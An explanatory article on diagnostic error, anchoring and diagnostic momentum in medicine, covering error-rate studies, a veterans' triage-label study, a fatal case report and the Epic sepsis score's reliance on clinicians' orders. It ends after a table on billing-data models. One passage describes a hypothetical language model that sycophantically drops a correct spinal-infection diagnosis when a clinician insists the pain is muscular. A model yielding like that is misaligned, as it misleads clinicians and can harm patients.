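# Clinician framing and diagnostic momentum in AI clinical decision support

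## Diagnostic error and the ways a clinician's view reaches a model

Diagnostic decision support is software that helps a clinician diagnose a patient. A decision-support model may return a risk score, a ranked list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) or a suggested next step. Its output depends on its input, most of which clinicians produce when they choose tests, write notes and word questions. Doctors sometimes fix on the first diagnosis a patient receives, and that diagnosis can gain authority as it passes from one colleague to the next. Researchers now ask whether software picks up the same error from the people who use it.

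A hypothetical 54-year-old man has had back pain for two weeks. His temperature is 38.1 °C, his pulse is 104, a blood marker of inflammation is high, and he had a skin infection a month ago. These findings fit a spinal abscess, a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord and paralyse him. His family doctor sends him to hospital with a letter, which could be written in three ways without any difference in his condition. One version opens with the line "mechanical back pain, needs stronger painkillers", meaning a strain of muscles or joints. Another opens with "back pain, ?spinal infection". A neutral version gives the findings without an opinion.

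Framing is how a case is presented, including its wording, order, emphasis and any attached opinion, as distinct from the clinical findings in it. Here the framing is in the letter, and the other terms describe what people do after reading it. Anchoring is holding to an early piece of information or first diagnosis and adjusting too little to later evidence, as when a hospital doctor starts from "mechanical back pain" and shifts only a little on seeing the fever. Confirmation bias affects how the doctor looks for evidence and interprets it. For example, the doctor asks about heavy lifting and old back trouble, puts the fast pulse down to pain, and never asks about the skin infection. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly, so that nobody orders a scan. If a worrying blood result arrives the next day, the anchored doctor reads it but adjusts too little, while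 the doctor who has already accepted the diagnosis may not look at it.

Diagnostic momentum occurs when people come to treat a tentative diagnosis as certain, without new evidence, as it passes between colleagues, notes or systems. For example, a hospital doctor copies "mechanical back pain" into the admission note, a nurse repeats it at handover, and by morning a physiotherapist treats the diagnosis as settled. Each of them may have reasoned sensibly from what the previous person wrote.

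### How often diagnosis goes wrong

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the main American advisory body on science and medicine, defines diagnostic error as failing to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem or to communicate it to the patient. This definition concerns the outcome. A provisional label is not an error in itself, because doctors narrow the possibilities as information comes in. If a night doctor had scanned the man with back pain in time, the episode would have counted as a near miss. Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher, instead looks for missed opportunities to make the correct diagnosis earlier, given the evidence then available, and the number of errors counted depends on which definition is used.

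The usual estimate is that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. It comes from *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014), which drew mainly on a year of primary care in two health systems, with 212,165 visits by 81,483 patients. A computer search flagged visits followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital admission or an unscheduled return, and reviewers read samples of the flagged and unflagged charts. They found errors in 141 of 674 visits before an admission, 36 of 669 before a return, and 13 of 614 unflagged visits. The study scaled these counts up to all the visits, then to the four-fifths of adults who seek outpatient care in a given year, and added small amounts for missed colorectal and lung cancer to reach 5.08%. Because most visits were unflagged, those 13 errors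 account for about 80% of the primary care total, and each represents roughly 700,000 adults in the national figure. Singh and colleagues think the true rate is higher, partly because chart review cannot find what nobody wrote down. They estimate that about half of the errors could cause severe harm.

*Diagnostic errors in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), estimated that 5.7% of emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% end in serious harm from one. The estimates, which set off a public dispute, would mean 7.4 million errors and some 250,000 deaths across more than 130 million visits a year. The review included 279 studies, but its overall rates came from three small ones in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, with 1,758 patients in total.

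Nine emergency-medicine organisations objected to the report in the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They wrote that emergency doctors stabilise patients and rule out immediate threats, so the first diagnosis is often provisional, and a different one after a stay on the ward does not prove a mistake. They added that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine at the time of the Spanish study and that Switzerland still had none. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) raised a related problem with the Spanish data, arguing that a changed diagnosis code is a poor stand-in for an error unless someone reviews the whole case.

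The 0.2% death rate is the least certain figure. It rests on one death among 503 Canadian patients, as ACEP Now (2023) pointed out. A standard 95% interval around one in 503 runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or between 6,500 and 1.4 million deaths over a year of American emergency visits. Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) replied for the review's authors that the literature is imperfect and needs confirmatory studies, but that the error and harm rates resemble those in other settings. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* also quoted the review authors' calculation that 0.2% of visits corresponds to 6.7% of emergency-related deaths, within the range of 5.2% to 13% from autopsy studies. The death rate is therefore plausible but still imprecise.

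*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) later provided better American data. It covered 302,837 emergency admissions for ten dangerous conditions among people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the US public insurance. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have happened anyway, so the researchers subtracted the background rate in similar patients, which left 3.2%. They call these errors "potential" because nobody read the charts. Their method also misses patients whom emergency doctors admit with the wrong diagnosis, which is how diagnostic momentum on a ward starts.

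Rates are higher in hospitals, partly because researchers have studied the sickest patients. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues had two trained clinicians review each of 2,428 records of adults who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals in 2019. The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of the records and judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. Schnipper, one of the investigators, cautioned in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study does not show how often errors occur in hospitals overall.

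Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, studied patients more like those on an ordinary ward. They reviewed the charts of 347 internal medicine patients from five Swiss hospitals in random order and found diagnostic errors in 52, or 15%. Before any discussion, the two reviewers, both experienced internists, had agreed on an error in only 18 patients and disagreed about whether there was one in 48. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.43. Agreement was 0.84 on a measure better suited to rare outcomes.

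Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated the national total in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the yearly number of cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those that end in death or permanent disability as a result. For stroke, doctors miss 17.5% of 952,000 yearly cases, about 166,000, and 9.8% of all cases, about 94,000, end in serious harm after a miss. Extrapolating to every disease, they estimated 795,000 serious harms a year (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000), including 371,000 deaths. A stricter count of cases, using only the principal diagnosis at hospital discharge, lowered the total to 549,000. The estimates leave out harm from overtesting and overdiagnosis.

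Estimates of how often spinal abscess is missed can depend heavily on method. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the miss rate at 62.1%, using clinical studies that counted missed and delayed diagnoses among people with the disease. Lin and colleagues put it at 15.6%, but they counted only people whom an emergency department had sent home shortly before their admission.

Some of these numbers illustrate three measures common in this research. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Lin and colleagues found 30-day mortality of 15.7% after a potential error and 14.9% without one, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about 5% in relative terms. An odds ratio divides the odds of something in one group by its odds in another. Among the Swiss patients with an error, 30 had a psychiatric or cognitive disorder and 22 did not, compared with 115 and 180 of the patients without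 an error, so the odds ratio is (30/22) ÷ (115/180), or about 2.1. A likelihood ratio divides the frequency of a finding among people with a condition by its frequency among people without it. For the same counts, it is 57.7% ÷ 39.0%, or about 1.5. Multiplying the odds of a condition before the finding by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Marx and colleagues recorded that doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or never in 40 of the 52 Swiss patients with a diagnostic error, and had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis in 26. These findings could reflect anchoring, but the doctors may also not have known how the true disease presents. Researchers have argued for years over which explanation matters more.

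In *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009), Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, describes the quality of reasoning as perhaps the most relevant of the individual factors behind missed diagnoses. He applies dual process theory, which divides thinking into fast and intuitive (Type 1) and slow and analytical (Type 2). Scott (2009), in *Errors in clinical reasoning*, argued that doctors mostly go wrong because human thinking is frail when cases are complex and time is short, and seldom because they know too little. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* reports that Mark Graber and colleagues sorted errors into no-fault, system-related and cognitive ones, and found cognitive factors in 74% of them. But the National Academies note that cognitive error can stem from inadequate knowledge or poor data gathering as well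 as from poor critical thinking, so 74% cannot be the share caused by biases.

Norman and Eva (2010), in *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, described a consensus that most errors come from cognitive biases, which researchers usually tie to fast thinking. Geoffrey Norman, of McMaster University in Canada, became the best-known critic of this view. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, argued that fast and slow thinking both produce errors, because associations in memory can mislead fast thinking and the small capacity of working memory limits slow thinking. Errors become less likely as expertise grows. They concluded that training doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas exercises that reorganise medical knowledge bring small but consistent gains. Morgenstern (2022), in *Decision Making in Emergency Medicine*, drew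 on Norman's work and added that premature closure and confirmation bias arise while a doctor gathers and combines data, which is closer to slow thinking than to fast. If so, this weakens the case for cognitive forcing strategies, deliberate steps that make a person reconsider a diagnosis, insofar as they work by replacing intuition with analysis.

The emergency-medicine organisations took a third position, that most medical errors are failures of the system around the doctor. They objected to the AHRQ review's use of malpractice claims, about 90% of which involved failures of judgement.

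The teaching evidence is a good argument against lectures on bias but a weaker one against the existence of bias, because a person can know all about anchoring and still anchor. Bias and lack of knowledge also overlap as explanations, since a doctor who has seen several spinal abscesses is harder to mislead with the words "mechanical back pain". The invented patient could help separate the two. If similar groups of doctors receive the same findings under different referral lines, any systematic difference in their diagnoses comes from the wording, because the groups have similar knowledge. A doctor who misses the abscess even in the neutral version more likely lacks knowledge. The same comparison works on software, where a tester can also give every version to the same model.

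### How a clinician's view gets in

The two main kinds of decision-support model are risk scores and language models. A risk score uses structured entries from the electronic record, such as age, pulse, laboratory results and drug orders, to compute the probability of an event such as the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its developers fit the formula to data from past patients whose outcomes they can look up. A language model generates text in response to text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A clinician can paste in a whole referral letter and ask for a differential diagnosis. The letter's wording can affect everything the language model produces, but not a risk score that uses only structured entries.

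A clinician's view can reach a model through recorded actions, without anyone stating an opinion. A doctor who suspects infection in the man with back pain orders blood cultures and an antibiotic, and both orders go into the record. If a risk score uses those orders as inputs, the doctor's own suspicion raises the predicted risk that the doctor then sees. A colleague who believed the "mechanical back pain" line would order neither, and the score would stay lower. Training data can carry the same influence. If developers treat the diagnosis codes that doctors entered as the truth, the model learns to predict what doctors write down, including any abscess that they coded as a strain.

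A clinician's view reaches a language model most obviously through the text of the request. A clinician who types "54-year-old with mechanical back pain, which painkiller next?" supplies a diagnosis and narrows the question to treatment. Even if the request also lists every finding accurately, an answer that accepts the diagnosis will miss the abscess causing the pain. The clinician can see this influence, delete the opinion and ask again, but cannot remove the effect of their own orders from a risk score.

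A clinician's view can also reach the model later in a conversation. Suppose the model puts spinal infection first on its list of diagnoses and the clinician replies that the pain is surely muscular. The model may then drop the infection, even though the reply contains no new finding. The diagnosis they settle on stays in the text the model uses to generate its next answers, much as a diagnosis in an admission note stays there for the next shift to read.

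Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct. A risk score that rises with a doctor's orders is not sycophantic, because no one has stated a view to the model. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Developers can try to train sycophancy out of a model, while reducing automation bias means changing how clinicians see and check its output. Sycophancy can also lead to automation bias. The doctor suggests muscular pain, the model agrees, and the doctor takes the agreement for a second opinion. The notes then appear to hold two independent judgements, although both come from the same line in the family doctor's letter.

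## Heart failure in the triage note: how a first label steers doctors

Before a doctor sees a patient in the emergency department, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit, and nurses word the same problem differently. For a breathless patient with known heart failure, one nurse may enter "SOB", for shortness of breath, and another "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. These differences accidentally create something close to an experiment that researchers cannot ethically run, which would mean sending real patients to hospital under randomly chosen referral lines to see what doctors miss.

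Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used this variation in the records of US veterans' hospitals. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid can back up into the lungs and cause breathlessness. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, also causes breathlessness and can kill quickly. A doctor who settles on heart failure may never look for a clot.

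The study covered 108,019 visits to 104 hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Nurses had mentioned heart failure in the triage note in 4.1% of the visits. Every patient already had a diagnosis of heart failure, so this label added no new medical fact. The researchers left out patients in hospice care, patients who had recently filled a prescription for a blood thinner, and patients who had seen another doctor that day, since the earlier appointment might have shaped the nurse's entry. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, pulse, oxygen level and the severity of the heart failure. They also compared each doctor's labelled patients with the same doctor's unlabelled ones, so that a doctor's habit of ordering many or few scans would cancel out.

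After adjustment, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of visits with the label and 13.4% without it, a difference of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third fewer tests. They ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, more often with the label (78.0% of visits against 71.1%). When they did test for a clot, they did so 90.4 minutes after arrival with the label and 74.9 minutes without it. This 15.5-minute delay is the least certain of the three results because only about 360 labelled patients had a clot test. Before adjustment, the delay was 8.3 minutes, with an interval that just included zero.

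### Two clots out of 43

Ly and colleagues then counted the clots, excluding anyone with an earlier clot diagnosis because it might have reappeared in the record as a new one.

| | Label present | Label absent |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 4,219 | 97,699 |
| Clots diagnosed within 30 days | 43 (1.0% of visits) | 1,081 (1.1% of visits) |
| Of these, found in the emergency department | 2 (4.7% of clots) | 231 (21.4% of clots) |

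The labelled group had about as many clots by day 30 as the unlabelled group, which suggests that nurses were not picking out patients who were less likely to have one. Emergency doctors found one in 21 of the clots in the labelled group, compared with one in five in the unlabelled group. The rest were found later, which is why the researchers describe the diagnoses as delayed. They assume that a clot present at the visit goes on causing breathlessness until someone finds it. That is reasonable for most patients, but some of the clots may have formed after the visit, for instance during a hospital stay, and the count omits anyone who died of an undiagnosed clot.

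Doctors found only two of the 43 clots in labelled patients during the emergency visit. At the rate for unlabelled patients, they would have found about nine. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about once in 400 tries, so the shortfall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the labelled rate runs from 0.6% to 15.8%, and two more early diagnoses would have doubled that rate. The shortfall amounts to about seven patients in eight years. Of the 891 clots that doctors found only after the emergency visit, 850 were in patients without the label. The researchers think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

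The similar 30-day totals also don't rule out a real difference in clots. The adjusted difference was 0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.36. On a base of 1.1%, the labelled patients could have had anywhere from a fifth fewer clots to a third more. The evidence for the drop in testing rests on thousands of visits and is much stronger than the evidence about clots.

### Whether the label did it

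JournalFeed, a site that summarises research for emergency doctors, objected that nobody knows why nurses mentioned heart failure for some patients, and that the choice was probably not random. It added that the tests in the study have uses besides finding lung clots.

The labelled patients differed from the others: 43.6% had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous year, against 25.5%. Fewer had a fast pulse (13.7% against 21.2%), low oxygen (7.1% against 12.7%) or chronic lung disease (51.7% against 69.1%). A doctor has some reason to think less about clots when a patient has a normal pulse and repeated heart failure admissions. But adjusting for these differences only narrowed the testing gap from 5.2 points to 4.6, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. The records still lacked some of what the doctor could see, such as coughed-up blood, which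 suggests a clot, or swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure. A triage nurse may also know that the patient comes in every few months with the same trouble.

Ly and colleagues answer with the 30-day totals. If those unrecorded signs had made a clot less likely, the labelled patients would have had fewer clots. This is a good answer, but it depends on how reliable the counts are. It also doesn't rule out that clots in the labelled group were as common but harder to recognise.

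Patients may also have suggested the cause themselves. Someone who has had heart failure for years may say "it's my heart again" to the nurse and then to the doctor, so the doctor may have been responding to the patient rather than the note. The researchers could not rule this out, but they pointed out that such a remark would have been no better than the note at indicating who had a clot. Either way, an opinion about the cause changed the testing, but the remedy differs. The researchers suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, which would achieve little if the patient then supplies the diagnosis. JournalFeed thought the triage information was fine and that doctors should work on how they respond to it.

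Researchers also dispute whether "anchoring" is the right word. Two correspondents, Aberegg and Graham, pointed out that the classic anchoring experiments used numbers. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) accepted this and agreed that controlled experiments on diagnoses would be useful, but held that theirs was among the first clinical evidence for the effect. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that a meaningful label differs from an arbitrary number because it gives the doctor a hypothesis, which the doctor may then try to confirm. They propose looking at which tests doctors order. More heart failure tests and fewer clot tests is roughly the pattern they would expect from confirmation bias. But a normal BNP result is also good evidence against heart failure, so ordering the test is not purely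 an attempt to confirm the label.

Some experiments have randomly assigned the first label. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 156 medical students assess a simulated heart attack. They first told some students that the diagnosis was a heart attack, told others that it was a pulmonary embolism, and gave the rest no diagnosis. According to the summary by Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, students who had heard a diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer questions and considered alternatives less systematically.

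Staal and colleagues tested the effect of suggested diagnoses in referral letters. They analysed data from 39 Dutch medical interns, each of whom diagnosed two letters with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct one and two with a wrong one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, differences that chance could explain. The researchers suspect that wrong suggestions did no visible harm to accuracy because beginners reason more slowly and so notice what does not fit. With only two letters of each kind per person, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. But the interns listed fewer possible diagnoses per case when the letter suggested one: 1.52 with a correct suggestion and 1.42 with a wrong one, compared with 1.85 without a suggestion. Taken with the veterans' data, these results suggest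 that a label narrows the search more reliably than it changes the final answer. In an emergency department, a narrower search can be enough to delay treatment.

### One patient, four days

The veterans' study covers only the first doctor. In *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'*, a case published in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015) follow a label through a whole team.

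The woman had diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis. She had grown more breathless over two months, with a dry cough, and had recently lost weight. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave the history without an interpreter. He was unsure which medicines she took. Her oxygen was low and her lungs crackled, but her legs were not swollen. A blood marker of heart failure was raised, and a trainee radiologist first read the chest X-ray as showing fluid congestion.

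A trainee doctor in the emergency department wrote the label, ordered furosemide (a drug that clears excess fluid), and handed the patient over as a woman with "hypertension, diabetes, and heart failure" who was coming in because the heart failure had worsened. Nobody had confirmed that she had ever had heart failure, so the handover presented a guess about that evening as part of her medical history.

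The night doctor had six other admissions and could not question the emergency doctor, whose shift had ended, or the son, who had gone home. The problem list from that night gave heart failure with no alternatives, and cited as confirmation the same blood marker and X-ray that had prompted the label. In the morning another trainee presented this account to the senior physician. The diagnosis had now passed through four doctors without any new evidence. The trainee and the senior physician ordered an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

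She kept coughing for two days. On day three, two junior doctors read the senior radiologist's report, which agreed with the first reading but also mentioned faint, scattered patches. They suggested that the problem was in her lungs. The senior physician replied that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, meaning that a doctor makes it from the overall picture, and the junior doctors did not raise their suggestion again. That night she worsened, and the team on duty added a steroid, an antibiotic and an inhaler.

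On day four, her old medication lists arrived and showed that for three or four months she had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system and makes tuberculosis more likely. Her echocardiogram, lost until then in a queue of unread scans, showed that her heart was pumping normally. A CT scan showed innumerable tiny nodules in her lungs. She went into respiratory failure while doctors were examining her airways, and another scan found a large pulmonary embolism. She died two weeks later of tuberculosis that had spread through her body.

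The team had neither the information about the infliximab nor the echocardiogram, either of which would have reopened the diagnosis. It did know how she had responded to the furosemide, which was that she passed the extra fluid and hardly improved. In a letter to the journal, *Cognitive bias and diagnostic error (November 2015)*, Field (2016) argued that doctors should question any first diagnosis they have not confirmed objectively within 24 hours, and that the next day's response to the drug was the natural check. Mull and colleagues answered in *In reply* (2016) that the junior doctors had revisited the diagnosis, and that medicine lacks objective criteria for heart failure of this kind. The lack of an agreed result that would rule out the diagnosis helps explain how the senior physician could dismiss the junior doctors and settle the matter by seniority.

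Field also thought the embolism might have come from a prescribing error. The ordering software had defaulted to the wrong form of heparin, the drug meant to prevent clots, and neither the tired trainee nor the pharmacist caught it. If so, her clot formed after she arrived. The veterans' 30-day totals may also include some clots that formed after arrival.

### Reviewers who know the ending

The hospital's review meeting discussed medication lists, interpreters and the late heart scan, but avoided the doctors' reasoning. Mull and colleagues, who knew how the patient had died, addressed that reasoning in a table of seven biases, including framing, anchoring, diagnostic momentum and overconfidence.

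In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and mark the biases they saw on a list. Half of the cases ended in a way that implied a correct diagnosis, and the physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases in each. The other half implied an error, and the average rose to 3.45. There was almost no agreement beyond chance on which biases were present (kappa 0.000 to 0.044). The physicians were not novices, since the researchers had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Geoffrey Norman, the critic of bias-based explanations, co-wrote the paper, and the result suits his position. It shows that people reading a case afterwards are poor at detecting biases, but not that the biases are imaginary.

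The same thing happens when doctors judge the quality of care. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 Dutch doctors case descriptions with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, assigned at random. For one patient with abdominal pain, 88% called the care adequate after a good outcome, 84% with no outcome and 44% after a bad one. Doctors who learned of the bad outcome also estimated its probability at 32%, compared with 15% among those told no outcome. Knowing about a good outcome can also raise ratings. In a chest pain case that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor care, 8% called the care adequate with no outcome and 24% after a good one. Only a case of excellent care got similar ratings regardless of the outcome.

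Hospitals mostly review cases that ended badly, so reviewers are primed to find faults in the reasoning. A review meeting's finding of "anchoring" is therefore weak evidence that anchoring took place, and identical reasoning about a patient who recovered may never be reviewed. Published error rates have the same weakness when reviewers know the final diagnosis as they read the charts. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that these reviewers tend to overestimate how likely that diagnosis looked at the time. Plaum and colleagues recommend reviewing cases whatever their outcome. A meeting could also withhold the outcome until its members have judged each decision, so that they judge as the Dutch doctors who were not told the outcome did.

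The veterans' study mostly avoids the problem because no reviewer had to judge anyone's reasoning. It measured whether doctors ordered a clot test, a decision they made before they knew who had a clot. Parts of the woman's case also avoid it, for a similar reason. The problem list with a single diagnosis dates from her first night in hospital, and the two junior doctors questioned it on day three, before anyone knew she had tuberculosis.

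## The Epic sepsis score: a model that picks up doctors' suspicion

In the veterans' study, a few letters in a triage note changed which tests doctors ordered. Orders like these go into the patient's electronic record, where a risk score can use them. Researchers have looked most closely for signs of this in the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model to warn staff before patients developed sepsis. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives.

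### From an order to a higher score

The original score came from a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, so that chance patterns in the training data have less effect. Epic fitted the model to pooled data from three healthcare organisations. The software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital set its alert at a score of six, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight.

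In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the director described a model with 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital stays and medication orders. Antibiotics were one of the inputs. If their weight were 0.7, an antibiotic order would roughly double the formula's odds of sepsis (e^0.7 is about 2), even if the patient's temperature, pulse and blood results had not changed since the last calculation. Doctors are often right about infection, so the order is useful evidence, but the doctor who placed it already has that information. The score could also rise around the time of a blood culture, which checks the blood for bacteria, even if the culture is not an input, because doctors who suspect sepsis tend to order the culture and the antibiotic at about the same time.

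Epic's training data strengthened the link. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who tested the score, said that Epic had in essence built it to detect sepsis when clinicians did, although clinicians miss some cases. Under that definition, an antibiotic order is almost the same as the outcome the model was trained to predict, and a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed was probably labeled as not having it.

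Researchers call this problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer that would not yet exist when a prediction could help. Leakage can also inflate a model's test results. If testers count scores from after treatment has begun, they credit the model with predicting something a doctor has already acted on.

### Three places to stop counting

The usual measure of a risk score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of patients with sepsis that the score flags against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, at every possible alert threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three without it score 5, 2 and 1. The patient with sepsis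 scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A patient in hospital for days has hundreds of scores, which testers have to reduce to one. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took the highest score up to a chosen cut-off time, because an alert fires the first time the score crosses the threshold. They then varied the cut-off time. The timeline below uses invented scores to show why this matters for the man with back pain. His condition follows the same course under both referral letters, and only his doctor's orders differ.

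| Hours after arrival | Letter: "?spinal infection" | Score | Letter: "mechanical back pain" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse records fever and fast pulse | 3 | Nurse records fever and fast pulse | 3 |
| 2 | Doctor orders blood culture and antibiotic | 3 | Doctor orders a painkiller | 3 |
| 4 | Waiting for results | 9 | Waiting for a physiotherapist | 4 |
| 6 | Meets sepsis criteria | 11 | Meets sepsis criteria | 5 |
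| 8 | On treatment | 14 | Doctor orders blood culture and antibiotic | 5 |
| 10 | On treatment | 15 | On treatment | 12 |

Over the whole stay, his highest score is 15 under the first letter and 12 under the second, so with an alert threshold of 6 the model appears to catch him both times. If only scores from before he meets the sepsis criteria count, the highest are 9 and 4, and the model catches him only when his doctor already suspected infection. If the scores must also come from before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotic, the highest are 3 and 4, and the model misses him both times. The score under the second letter stays at 4 because he meets the criteria before anyone orders either.

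Kamran and colleagues applied these cut-offs to 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a clinician had recognised the illness. Lactate rises in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

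| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged (sensitivity) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before any sign of treatment, the score ranked patients no better than chance. Only 5% of the patients it flagged at that stage developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert gave staff no useful information.

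Reporters sometimes misread these numbers. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time. But an AUROC of 0.87 means that if you pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, the model has an 87% chance of scoring the patient with sepsis higher. The model would have alerted staff to 79% of sepsis cases, most of them too late to help.

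### Borrowed suspicion or too little data

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may simply reflect that the record holds less data of every kind early in a stay, which could make any model perform badly. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this by dividing the sepsis patients into five groups, based on how many orders were on record when treatment began, and comparing the two cut-offs within each group. The score did worse before treatment in all five groups, which suggests that scarce data was not the whole cause. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew, which suggests that scarce data contributed.

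For the other check, they built a simple baseline model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinician orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria and 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The extra 0.06 is a rough measure of how much Epic's score relied on doctors' orders. The other three-fifths of Epic's drop also occurred in the baseline model, which had no access to those orders. This division is inexact because the two models differ in other ways, but it supports a more modest claim than the University of Michigan headline, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*. Kamran and colleagues attribute the drop to a combination of reliance on orders and scarce early data.

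Taking the highest score may also have lowered the result. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. A patient whose scores are counted for longer has more chances to get a high one. This may help explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, and why the baseline model's AUROC also fell.

The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.53 when the researchers stopped the count only at the blood culture, and 0.61 when they stopped it only at the order for fluids, hardly lower than at the sepsis criteria. Doctors give fluids for many reasons, but a blood culture usually means they strongly suspect an infection in the blood, so this pattern is expected if the score was following their suspicion. Scarce data would also produce it, since cultures tend to come before fluids, when less data is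 available.

### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, had already asked how well a model could predict patients' risk from clinicians' actions alone. They separate the decision to order a test, which reflects a doctor's concern when the order isn't routine, from the result, which describes the patient's body. They cite an earlier finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive for three years than patients with normal counts taken at unusual hours, such as the middle of the night, when a blood test usually means that somebody was worried.

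The researchers used hospital bills from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals from 2013 to 2018. The bills list what staff did but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For example, a bill shows that a doctor ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, but not whether the level was high. The models predicted three outcomes from the patient's demographics, details of the admission and every charge from the first calendar day. The researchers compared the results with those of published models that had used full electronic records.

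| Outcome | AUROC from bills | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

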